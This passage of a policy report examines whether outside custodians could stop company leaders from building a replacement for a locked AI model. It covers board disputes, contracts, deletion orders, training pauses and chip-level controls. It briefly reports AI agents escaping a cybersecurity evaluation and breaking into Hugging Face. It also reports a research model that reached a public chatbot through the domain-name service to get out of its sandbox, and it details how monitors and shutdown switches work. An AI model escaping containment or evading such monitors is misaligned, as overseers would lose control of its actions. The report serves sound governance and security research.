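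Rivals who distilled a frontier model also had to wait until they could query it. Leaders inside the company can begin as soon as a checkpoint gives useful answers. If custodians take control of a model only when it is released, leaders could already have saved months of its answers. If custodians control it from the start of training and limit queries to it, leaders would have to distill older or weaker models, as competitors do before a release.

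## Disputes, contracts and government orders that tested control over models

Rivals' release dates show how fast a capable developer can catch up, but not whether anyone could have stopped it. No company's leaders are known to have tried to replace a locked model. The closest evidence is five episodes in which a board, a business partner, a government or the company itself controlled some, but not all, of what goes into a model.

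### The board that lost OpenAI's staff

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. The law firm WilmerHale later found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, so they also had final formal authority over its models, code and data.

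They had much less control over the employees and the chips. OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centers, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, held a license to OpenAI's technology. By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman a new research group to lead. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter in which they threatened to follow him and said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, compute, data and rights to carry on. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

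Nadella's list closely matches the inputs that weight custody does not restrict. He made this argument against custody during a real dispute, and it helped settle the dispute before anyone had trained a replacement model.

He was also bargaining, and nobody tested the claim. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Repeating that run on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100, would have taken about 85 days at 35% utilization. Microsoft would not have needed to repeat it, because its license already let it run GPT-4 for its own customers. Custodians who lock a company's own copy of a model therefore also have to deal with any copies or rights that the company's partners hold.

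Microsoft tried something similar on a smaller scale in March 2024, when it hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer. Seventeen months later it released MAI-1-preview, which it had trained on about 15,000 H100s. The model entered a popular public ranking of chatbots in 13th place. Microsoft had money, chips, an experienced team and a license to OpenAI's technology, but its model was still behind the frontier. It may not have been trying very hard, since it could already sell OpenAI's models. Still, its experience is a reason to doubt that a company with all the inputs can produce a frontier model on demand.

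OpenAI's staff decided the outcome in 2023 by siding with the leader. They had reason to, since the board had explained little, the company looked close to collapse, and many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued it at $86 billion. Keyholders who refused a chief executive's request might face a similar letter from staff, particularly if they could not explain the refusal in public. Fewer employees would presumably sign for a leader who wanted a model to seize power, but only if they knew what the model was for.

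### A contract that separates methods from weights

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI also produced a contract that separates a model's ingredients more finely than most custody proposals do. OpenAI (2025) summarized new terms on October 28. Several of them depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

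| What OpenAI makes | Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Models and products, including any made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Research: confidential development methods, and models meant only for research or internal use | Until 2030, or until an expert panel verifies AGI if that comes sooner |
| Architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code | Retained, because the agreement does not count them as research |
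| Consumer hardware | None |

This is almost the reverse of weight custody, because Microsoft keeps the weights and the code for adapting them but loses its rights to the methods sooner. A company with only the weights can run and fine-tune a model, but it needs the methods to build the next generation. The negotiators evidently thought the methods valuable enough to need a separate expiry date. They also put unreleased models in the same category as methods, so a partner with years of rights to OpenAI's products could lose its rights to the models OpenAI was running internally.

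One clause applies compute thresholds to Microsoft's models if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI. OpenAI describes the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, but gives no numbers. It also doesn't say whether a threshold is a ceiling or a level above which some other condition applies. A ceiling seems more likely, since OpenAI had an interest in limiting what a partner could build with its technology.

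If it is a ceiling, it is a useful precedent, because two large companies have agreed to limit training as well as access. Custodians who copied it would need a much lower number, though, because a ceiling far above today's leading models would not prevent a company from training a replacement for one of them. If the ceiling were 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP per model, ten times what Grok 4 took, a company could repeat Grok 4's entire training run with a tenth of its allowance. The ceiling would also loosen as algorithms improved. With a threefold gain each year, a model trained at the ceiling two years after the companies signed would match one that would have needed nine times the ceiling when they signed.

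Whether the clause applies also depends on where Microsoft's know-how came from. Microsoft could avoid it by using only its own methods, but after years of collaboration it would be hard to tell which methods those were. The published terms set up an expert panel to verify AGI but don't appoint anyone to check how much compute Microsoft uses. A custodian would face the same problem if a leader insisted that a new model used nothing from the locked one.

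*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) shows how the agreement has since changed. In February 2026 the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. In April they made Microsoft's license non-exclusive, though it still runs through 2032, and made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technological progress. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. The April terms he quotes don't mention the compute thresholds, which applied only until someone declared AGI, so the thresholds may have lapsed or may no longer have an end date.

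### Orders to delete a model and what it came from

Regulators have sometimes taken a model away from the company that made it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did this to Everalbum, the company behind the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition in the app, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses.

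A settlement announced in January 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' biometric information. The last requirement was the important one because in earlier privacy cases, as FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra complained, companies had kept algorithms that got much of their value from data the companies should never have had.

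The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Its Kurbo app, a weight-loss program for children as young as eight, had collected data from users under 13 without proper parental consent. WW paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

These orders prohibit models based on what they were developed from, so an order against anything developed "in whole or in part" with certain data also covers checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and copies that nobody has listed. A custody arrangement that names particular files covers only those files, but custodians could borrow the orders' wording to extend it to any model derived from the one in custody.

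They would have to draft it carefully, because distillation can obscure what a model was derived from. If a company trains a teacher on forbidden photos and then trains a student only on the teacher's answers, the student never processes a forbidden photo. A court might well decide that the company had still used the photos in part, but it would be safer for custodians to mention a model's outputs explicitly.

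Both companies kept their staff, computers and general know-how, and both could train again on data they had obtained properly. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, said that the face recognition model it released in September 2020, four months before the settlement was announced, used no data from Ever's users. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to replacing a forbidden model. The FTC had no reason to object, since it wanted to stop the company from profiting from misused data, not to keep it out of face recognition.

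The FTC went further in December 2023 in a case against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms made from them, and stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The ban applied to any replacement system, wherever it came from. The equivalent for a frontier AI company would be a ban on unapproved training runs above some size, which would burden the company much more than the face recognition ban burdened Rite Aid because its business is training models.

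Enforcement relied heavily on the companies, which did the deleting themselves and confirmed it to the FTC, with legal penalties for lying. That is reasonable for a photo app, but it would be weak protection against a leader already planning a crime.

### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as the legal publication Lawfare recounted that October. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

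The order controlled who could use two finished models, and there is no sign that it stopped training. Anthropic later charted results for unreleased models, including one from August, and some of the work on that model probably took place while the order was in force. It is less clear whether Anthropic's own staff had to stop using the two finished models. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States can legally count as an export, so an order like this might have kept some engineers from using a model while their American colleagues still could.

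A withdrawal from the market would not stop a leader who wanted a private model, and it might help. The company would keep the weights, chips and staff, and nobody outside it would have access to anything as good.

The speed of the order is more encouraging. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 around June 9. If that was one of the two models, the government acted within about three days of the release, far faster than custodians would need to act in most of the scenarios above. But officials could learn of the model from its public release, and they would get no such notice of a training run inside a company.

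The European Union has a similar power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, reports that since August 2026 the EU has been able to order a model off its market. The EU's AI Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover a replacement model kept inside the company. Some bills in the US Congress would apply earlier, to training itself.

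### Whom the companies' own security leaves out

Companies' rules for their own weights are the closest thing to custody that currently exists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and describes weight security as measures to keep unauthorized actors from accessing the weights. That description does not cover a chief executive who decides who is authorized.

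Anthropic's security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. That presumably includes a chief executive, who could request access. Read literally, the definition also includes some staff at the cloud companies whose data centers Anthropic uses, although Anthropic seems to have meant only people with permission to handle the weights, not everyone who can access the machines.

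Amazon says that its Nitro servers give its operators no way to read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap in that claim. Critics reply that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have often broken into it. Even if Amazon is right, the design restricts only Amazon's access. Anthropic is the customer, so its leaders keep whatever access they had.

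OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes comparable measures. It says the company encrypts unreleased weights, monitors them, and restricts access with controls such as logging and approval by several parties. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and limits how fast authorized staff can query unreleased models through an interface. Those limits could slow distillation if they applied to everyone. The framework doesn't identify the approvers or indicate that any of them work outside the company.

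Security of this kind provides much of what a custody arrangement would need, including encrypted storage, approval by more than one person, and a record of who did what. But it is not independent of leadership, which appoints the approvers, can change the rules, and decides what happens after an alert. A company could keep nearly all of this system and have outsiders give some of the approvals.

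### Stopping runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best-documented cases of a frontier company halting its own training. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later another model got out of its restricted environment.

| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
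| July, right after the break-in | Frontier models' output in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Individual workloads, once OpenAI judged that each could safely resume |
| Two weeks, disclosed August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations, apparently during the same period |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Work on less capable models, as far as the announcements show |

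The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote that tighter security had made its frontier research much more expensive and delayed it, and estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. A frontier company will evidently accept expensive interruptions, at least when its leaders agree they are necessary.

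According to the same document, the system pages the safety, security and research teams when monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Constantin reported on September 2 that OpenAI had also told Democrats in the House of Representatives it was building an automatic shutdown.

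The test came 18 days later. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reconstructs the incident from OpenAI's report. A research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post without access to the live internet. It found it could still reach the service that translates domain names into network addresses, and it used that service to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring took at most 15 minutes to raise an alert, and three minutes after that someone was looking into it. The automatic stop that should have ended the run failed, and staff were unsure whether the run was supposed to stop. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

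Detection took minutes and the response took hours. A delay of hours would matter little against a leader who needs weeks to train a replacement, but the cause of the delay matters more. The people on duty had seen the alert and were technically able to end the run, but they did not know whether they were supposed to. If the run had belonged to the chief executive, that uncertainty could have lasted much longer.

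OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after the incident. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), work would resume once OpenAI had validated its fixes and finished further adversarial testing. OpenAI would not resume training the model involved and planned a new run to replace it. That a frontier company openly abandoned one training run and started another is some evidence that replacing a model is ordinary in this industry. OpenAI has not said how long the new run took.

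On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would help custodians, because someone would have to justify each run in writing. But OpenAI proposed to write and assess the documents itself, or at least did not commit to giving anyone else a veto.

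### Thirty-five seconds, and who gives the order

By November OpenAI had a better way to shut off research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model generates output and can stop a job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of a suspicious job. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the system is working again.

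A switch that works this way would stop a company from building a replacement through reinforcement learning or distillation from a running teacher, because both depend on a model's output. Control Room as described would not stop pretraining, or training a student on answers the company had already stored, because neither needs a model to generate anything. OpenAI can surely end those jobs in other ways, since it runs the machines, but custodians who wanted to use a similar system would need to extend it to every job that changes weights.

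Jobs do not run when Control Room is down, which makes it well suited to custody because a leader could not get around the switch by breaking it. However, a leader could still give orders to its operators, who work for the company and decide which jobs have permission.

At OpenAI, automatic monitors can pause a run, and the three teams on call are expected to pause one if they can't resolve an alert. It is less clear who can approve a restart. In August OpenAI wrote that it was working toward clearer rules about "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", a passage that Zinner quotes, and the September confusion suggests that the rules were not yet clear enough. For decisions about safeguards in general, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.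 That text dates from 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise it.

OpenAI is not unusual in this. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) pieced together the control structure of a typical frontier company from published safety policies and regulations. They found that the documents give nobody the authority to pause, restrict or reroute AI systems inside the company, one of four required actions left unassigned. They also found a named role with the power to widen a model's deployment, but none with the power to narrow it. Companies may have filled these roles without announcing it, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, but an outside custodian would still need to know whom to contact.

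Outsiders also learned late that the pause was over. OpenAI resumed work on October 1, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) carried the company's announcement of the restart on October 23, about three weeks later. In the earlier invented example, three weeks was long enough to distill a replacement. OpenAI had no duty to report the restart in advance, and the gap is not sinister. But a custodian who relied on public statements would have started monitoring about three weeks after work resumed.

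### Cases that nobody would hear about

None of these five episodes involved leaders trying to replace a model that someone had locked. They are also a skewed sample, because each became public through a dispute, a legal order or a voluntary disclosure. A leader who quietly and successfully trained a replacement would leave no case to study. Custodians therefore can't use these episodes to estimate how often leaders would try or how long a replacement would take.

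A single counterexample can refute a general claim, and these cases provide several. Legal authority over a company doesn't always give a board control of its staff, and an alarm that reaches a person within minutes doesn't always lead to a prompt stop. Controls can also extend beyond the weights. Microsoft and OpenAI attached compute thresholds to training, and the FTC acted against models on the basis of the data used to build them.

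The record at OpenAI probably makes the controls look stronger than they are, because its leaders wanted the escaped model stopped. Nobody argued with the monitors, delayed the investigation or claimed that the run was authorized. A company could get more relevant evidence from a drill in which a senior executive, with the board's knowledge, orders an unapproved training run and the board measures how long it takes anyone to object.

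## Expert judgments on locking up data, code and know-how

Locking up a model's weights would constrain company leaders more if the custodians also controlled some of the inputs needed to build a replacement. Engineers have studied shared control of compute, the most obvious of these inputs, but data, code and know-how have had less attention. The best evidence on them comes from RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, in which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked security experts how a company could protect the techniques behind its models.

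These techniques can be as small as a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain or as large as a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. The RAND study covers methods of cleaning and selecting data, but not raw datasets, compute or the weights.

### How the experts rated the threats

Ten experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more contributed remotely. Most of these 20 were specialists in computer security, hardware or espionage. RAND lists one participant as an expert in AI research and one as an expert in AI safety. The researchers also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts.

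For each way of stealing know-how, the experts judged, yes or no, whether an attacker of a given strength could do it and whether defenses could stop it. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score therefore reflects how many experts said yes, not how easy they thought the attack would be. They then compared the attackers' scores with the defenses' scores and adjusted security levels that looked too weak or too strong. The report doesn't include the scores, so readers can't tell which findings were close.

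The final list has 44 attack routes, 38 of them from RAND's 2024 report on weights. Four of the six new ones involve watching or listening to people at work, or drawing them into conversation. The other two are former employees and poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, but they worried most about staff who give secrets away in casual conversation or at conferences.

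The study reuses the five-level scale of the 2024 report. Each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | No internal test models on the open internet |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behavior, no personal devices |
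| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year and $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years and $1 billion | Isolated buildings, no remote work, perhaps living quarters on site |

A company can keep weights on its servers and ban them from laptops, but it can't do the same with know-how that is spread across files and people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalization the central defense, which means dividing know-how so that few people have all of it.

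They illustrate this with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how it affects another team's secret training recipe. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2 she gets only a summary. At level 3 the recipe has a codeword, ALPINE. The system logs the transfer of the summary and raises an alert because the two teams have had no earlier transfers. At level 4 two ALPINE staff must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. At level 5 she doesn't know who works on ALPINE, and two people carry the summary on a storage device to a handoff point.

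### Leaders don't need to steal anything

Like the 2024 report on weights, this study is about theft. Company leaders don't need to steal the know-how, because they either have it already or can order staff to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count an insider as a threat if the insider passes know-how to an unauthorized party. A chief executive who has the company's engineers use ALPINE on its own chips is not a threat in this sense, because the know-how stays within the company.

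Leaders don't need to read the training recipe to get a replacement model. If the chief executive of Dr. Chen's company wanted one, they would order the ALPINE team to build it, and Dr. Chen's team would supply the data. Every compartment would stay intact, and every transfer would be approved.

Compartments might even help such a leader. In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend separating the teams that filter training data, but warn that this lowers productivity and concentrates power among the few people who know the whole process. An engineer who sees only one part of a project is also less likely to notice that the parts add up to an unapproved model. RAND's experts also worried that an AI assistant with access to all of a company's code could reveal one compartment's secrets to people in another. A leader with such an assistant could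 collect the company's methods without asking any engineer.

Some of RAND's measures would constrain leadership if people outside the company had a role in them:

| Measure | RAND level | Would it bind leadership? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the most sensitive keys among several holders | 3 | Yes, if leadership can't gather enough shares without an outsider |
| Two-person access to the most sensitive know-how | 4 | Yes, if one of the two is an outsider |
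| Logs on media that nobody can overwrite | 4 | They would preserve evidence, but an outsider has to read it |
| Independent assessment of each compartment | 4 | Only if the assessors report to someone outside the company |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | 2 | Only if leadership doesn't control who receives the reports |
| Compulsory vacations and job rotation | 4 | Slightly, since a stand-in may question an unusual run |
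| Monitoring of staff behavior | 3 | No, if the monitors work for leadership |
| Confidentiality agreements, exit searches, travel limits | 1–5 | No |
| Shielded rooms, masked windows | 4 | No |

Outsiders matter because, as Banerjee and Aarne write, senior leaders can pass off unusual access as a business need and may influence internal reviews. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that senior executives and technical leads will be among the last people AI replaces. The staff who might object could therefore be gone while the leaders still have access.

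Custody can cover files that contain know-how, but even an outsider with a veto couldn't make engineers forget what they know.

### Data, tasks and code

Files differ in how easily someone could copy them and in how much it would hurt research to require several people to approve their use. The sizes below are rough figures for a model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text. The last column is a judgment, since nobody appears to have measured the harm to research.

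| Asset | Rough size | Who needs it daily | Cost of shared control to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated training text | 40 terabytes | Data teams, while others mostly need samples | Low, if samples stay freely available |
| Reinforcement learning tasks and graders | Gigabytes or more | Post-training staff | High |
| Training code | A few megabytes | Most technical staff | Very high |
| One older or base checkpoint | 1 terabyte | Post-training and safety researchers | Moderate |
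| 800,000 stored answers | 16 gigabytes | Post-training, safety and product staff | Moderate |

Leadership could collect raw data from the public web again, so custodians can't make it scarce. The curated version is more valuable because it reflects years of decisions about what to remove and how to mix the rest. Banerjee and Aarne propose that several people approve any change to a dataset and that companies store data on media that nobody can rewrite. Both measures stop someone from secretly adding poisoned examples. But a training run only reads the data, so a leader could train a replacement without breaking either rule. They also recommend keeping several copies in different places, which protects against sabotage but gives custodians more copies to lock.

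Restricting who can read the training data might be practical, because full-size training runs are rare and most experiments need far less data. A company could give researchers a fixed 1% sample, or 100 billion tokens, and require the keyholders' consent to use the rest. Everyone would need to get the same sample, because a leader could otherwise combine different samples into the full set. The restriction wouldn't affect copies made before it took effect, and a leader could still use public data instead.

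Reinforcement learning needs tasks for the model to attempt and graders, programs or models that score the attempts. Many of these are private, so they are harder to replace than web pages. They are also small, and staff revise them constantly, partly because models find ways to score well without doing the task properly. Requiring outside approval for every revision would slow post-training badly. A less disruptive arrangement would keep the best graders on a sealed server that returns only scores. Custodians could then count the scoring requests, which could reveal a large unapproved run because it would need so many. The server wouldn't stop a leader from training a replacement model in skills like competition mathematics, because questions with known answers are available elsewhere.

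Training code is the worst candidate for custody. A pipeline of 50,000 lines takes up about two megabytes, so at RAND's example speed limit for weights, someone could copy it off the server in five hours, while copying the weights would take centuries. Engineers also need to read and change the code all day. Controlling which code may run on large groups of chips makes more sense, and is a form of control over compute.

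### Old checkpoints and stored answers

Older checkpoints suit custody much better because they are as large as the final weights, and the same encryption and keyholders can protect them. Finding them all is harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list training checkpoints and abandoned code repositories among the copies that companies may guard less carefully than the main one.

Shared control would limit researchers' freedom somewhat, because they often start experiments from a base checkpoint. Custodians could let researchers use small and outdated models freely and require consent only for checkpoints close to the frontier. Deleting a checkpoint is safer than locking it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies avoid training models without safety restrictions except for particular evaluations, and perhaps delete those models afterward. Deletion is sensible for a temporary test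 model, but deleting every old checkpoint would destroy evidence that auditors might need to trace a secret loyalty.

Proposals for better records would also create more checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne want a detailed history of how training changed a model, possibly with a copy of the weights before and after every update, though they expect this to take too much storage. If each update used 10 million tokens, the example model would need a million updates, and saving one copy per update would fill a million terabytes. Custodians would have to lock up every copy good enough to build on.

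A model's stored answers may be the most urgent thing to lock up, because leaders could distill a replacement from them without querying the locked model. The 800,000 examples used to train the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 would fit on a memory stick if each were 5,000 tokens long. A frontier company has far more than that in customer conversations, test results and synthetic training data.

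Locking up these records is difficult because safety staff need many of them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies log how people use their models and search the logs for signs of a coup, since misuse may become visible only over many conversations. But a complete log of a model's answers is also excellent distillation data. Companies could encrypt the logs and let reviewers search them through an AI system that reports suspicious activity but doesn't release the answers in bulk. Davidson and colleagues suggest something similar for giving outside auditors access to sensitive data.

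Custodians would also need to know which files contain the locked model's answers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each piece of synthetic data, because a student model can pick up a hidden trait from a teacher model's data. These records would also help custodians find distillation material if staff keep them honestly, but they cannot prove that nobody kept an extra copy.

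If custodians could lock up only one of these assets along with the weights, older checkpoints would probably be the best choice, because a good checkpoint is leadership's quickest starting point for both further training and distillation. Stored answers would come next, then the full curated dataset. Locking the code would damage research the most, and engineers could rewrite much of it from memory.

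### Measures against tampering

Davidson and colleagues propose three controls on how a company makes its models: separation of duties, code review and fingerprints. They designed these mainly to stop someone from inserting a secret loyalty into a model, so the controls do less to prevent a leader from retraining one.

Separation of duties divides the work so that nobody controls every stage. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, one team writes the rules for how a model should behave, a second writes general code for turning such rules into training examples, a third produces the examples for a particular model, and a fourth trains it. Someone on the third team could add suspicious examples, but would find it harder to also change the rules and the training code to hide them. Davidson and colleagues want different human teams to keep control of different stages even after AI can do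 all the work.

A leader with authority over all four teams could still order a replacement, but more people would have to take part, and each could refuse or report it. Separating duties this way only helps if those people know enough about the project to recognize a problem, so the company should tell each team what the model is for and who approved it, even if it keeps the technical details secret.

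Code review requires several people to read all the code that goes into a model. Davidson and colleagues expect a sophisticated loyalty to need unusual code, which a reviewer might catch, though two people could conspire to write and approve it. Review is much weaker against retraining, because a leader who repeats an earlier training run can use code that reviewers have already approved, and only the changes to post-training would be new.

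Changing even one weight changes a model's fingerprint, so comparing fingerprints reveals later tampering. Banerjee and Aarne consider this practical for finished models but much harder during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version for comparison. They suggest research into training runs that auditors could repeat exactly.

A replacement model would have a different fingerprint, and the locked model's fingerprint would still match. Fingerprints could help if custodians kept a list of approved models. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorize each model before release, and that someone independently check that the released version is the one they authorized. Customers or a military buyer could then reject an unlisted model, but this check would not apply to a leader who ran the replacement privately.

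### What expert opinion can settle

RAND's experts agreed most about compartmentalization, the danger from insiders and the basic measures at levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about expensive physical protections and measures that would hurt productivity. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded buildings and soundproof rooms were worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against hostile states. Hardly anyone disputed that strong security was necessary or that it was costly, but the experts disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs for a particular company.

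Agreement among people who have spent careers attacking and defending organizations is good evidence about how secrets leak, but weaker evidence about how much a control would slow AI research, because few of the participants did that research. The researchers later sought comments from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which may have corrected some mistakes. The study also borrowed its levels and most of its attack routes from RAND's earlier work on weights, so its similar conclusions don't independently confirm RAND's.

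The expert judgments are also dated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, 14 months after the workshop, and AI agents took on much more research work in that time. Protecting know-how will matter less if agents can rediscover a missing technique or do the work of an engineer who refuses to help.

Leading developers have admitted that they can't yet stop sophisticated insiders. These admissions usefully supplement expert judgments, because companies have little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes the admissions and proposes that companies report the details of their defenses to regulators confidentially, because a malicious insider could exploit published details. Custodians would need the same information and should ask for it before relying on any internal control.

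No one in the RAND study estimated how many weeks a lock on data, old checkpoints or stored answers would add to the replacement time. Engineers who have trained frontier models could estimate this separately for each asset. A company could test a few of the estimates by having one team rebuild a small model with all the company's files and another rebuild it without the old checkpoints and stored answers. The difference in their times would show which locks were worth using, though it would be a poor guide to a frontier model's exact replacement time.

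## Engineering studies of shared control over compute and training runs

Compute is the input that researchers most often propose to control, because retraining a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Chips also cannot be copied, whereas locks on data, stored answers and old checkpoints fail if somebody has kept a copy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that distinguish compute from data, algorithms and finished models. Compute is detectable because training needs physical infrastructure, excludable because governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and quantifiable because the number of operations is a rough guide to a model's ability.

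Advanced chips also come from very few suppliers. Many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers, while each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 worldwide (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

A limited supply of new chips doesn't restrain a company that has already bought its chips, though. To keep leaders from using those chips for an unapproved training run, custodians need a check that leaders can't switch off, a separate owner for the machines, or an inspector who can find out what the machines did.

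### Several signatures to start a run

Belfield describes a mechanism called multiparty control, in which the chips for a training run start working only after every party has cryptographically approved the workload. Belfield proposed it for arms control rather than company governance, as part of an agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The approval requirement would make smuggled chips useless.

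The mechanism would also suit weight custody, because the same five keyholders could approve both training runs and uses of the finished weights. The cryptography is routine. Someone writes a file that describes the run, sets a limit on operations and an expiry date, and includes fingerprints of the code, the data and any starting weights. Each keyholder who agrees signs the file with a private key. The chips, or the software that assigns jobs to them, check the signatures and don't start the run unless enough are valid. If anyone changes the file after it is signed, the signatures no longer match it.

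Belfield's version gives every party a veto, which would make it unreliable in daily use. If each of five keyholders can respond on 95% of days, all five can respond on only 77% of days (0.95⁵), while at least three can respond on 99.9%.

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative and put multiparty approval in the lowest category. Nobody had built a prototype or worked out who would choose the signers, how to manage the keys, what should happen when a signer doesn't respond, or how much delay the approvals would add.

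A company could build a cruder version into its job-scheduling software much sooner by requiring outside signatures in a system like OpenAI's Control Room. But leadership could order staff to remove the check, so it would bind leaders only if outsiders could see the removal and had time to respond.

### Chips that stop without a license

Putting the check inside the chip would make it much harder to remove. In a design by Petrie that Ansari reviews, each chip contains thousands of small security blocks, and each block controls logic that the chip can't work without. A block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. A signed license refills the allowance, and a block that runs out starts causing faults. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

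Another design seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all the chip's inputs and outputs. The second processor counts operations and can wipe its secrets or blow fuses if someone opens the enclosure. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but nobody has published an estimate of how much this design would slow the chip. The cheapest option is to reuse counters that H100s already contain. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a hostile owner because the counters are debugging tools that firmware can access.

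A lock can slow a chip down instead of disabling it completely. Under one form of offline licensing, a chip drops to 1% of its normal speed when its license expires, so a 29-day training run would take almost eight years.

These designs would constrain leaders better than anything else in this section, because they are meant for cases where the owner has the chips and wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would then take four more years to spread widely. If the firms started now, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips without locks would keep working in the meantime, though Belfield points out that companies must keep buying new generations to stay at the frontier.

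Ansari argues that engineers should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. That is a sensible target for custody, since a leader who breaks a lock still needs time to train a replacement model. Somebody has to check for tampering often enough to catch it before that training finishes, which might mean every week or two.

### Data centers that someone else owns

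A developer that rents its machines already depends on a company its leaders don't run. Cloud providers record which chips a customer has, how long it uses them, how the chips are connected, and how much power and bandwidth they draw. Providers can also suspend an account. Ansari rates both the record-keeping and the power to refuse service as deployable now.

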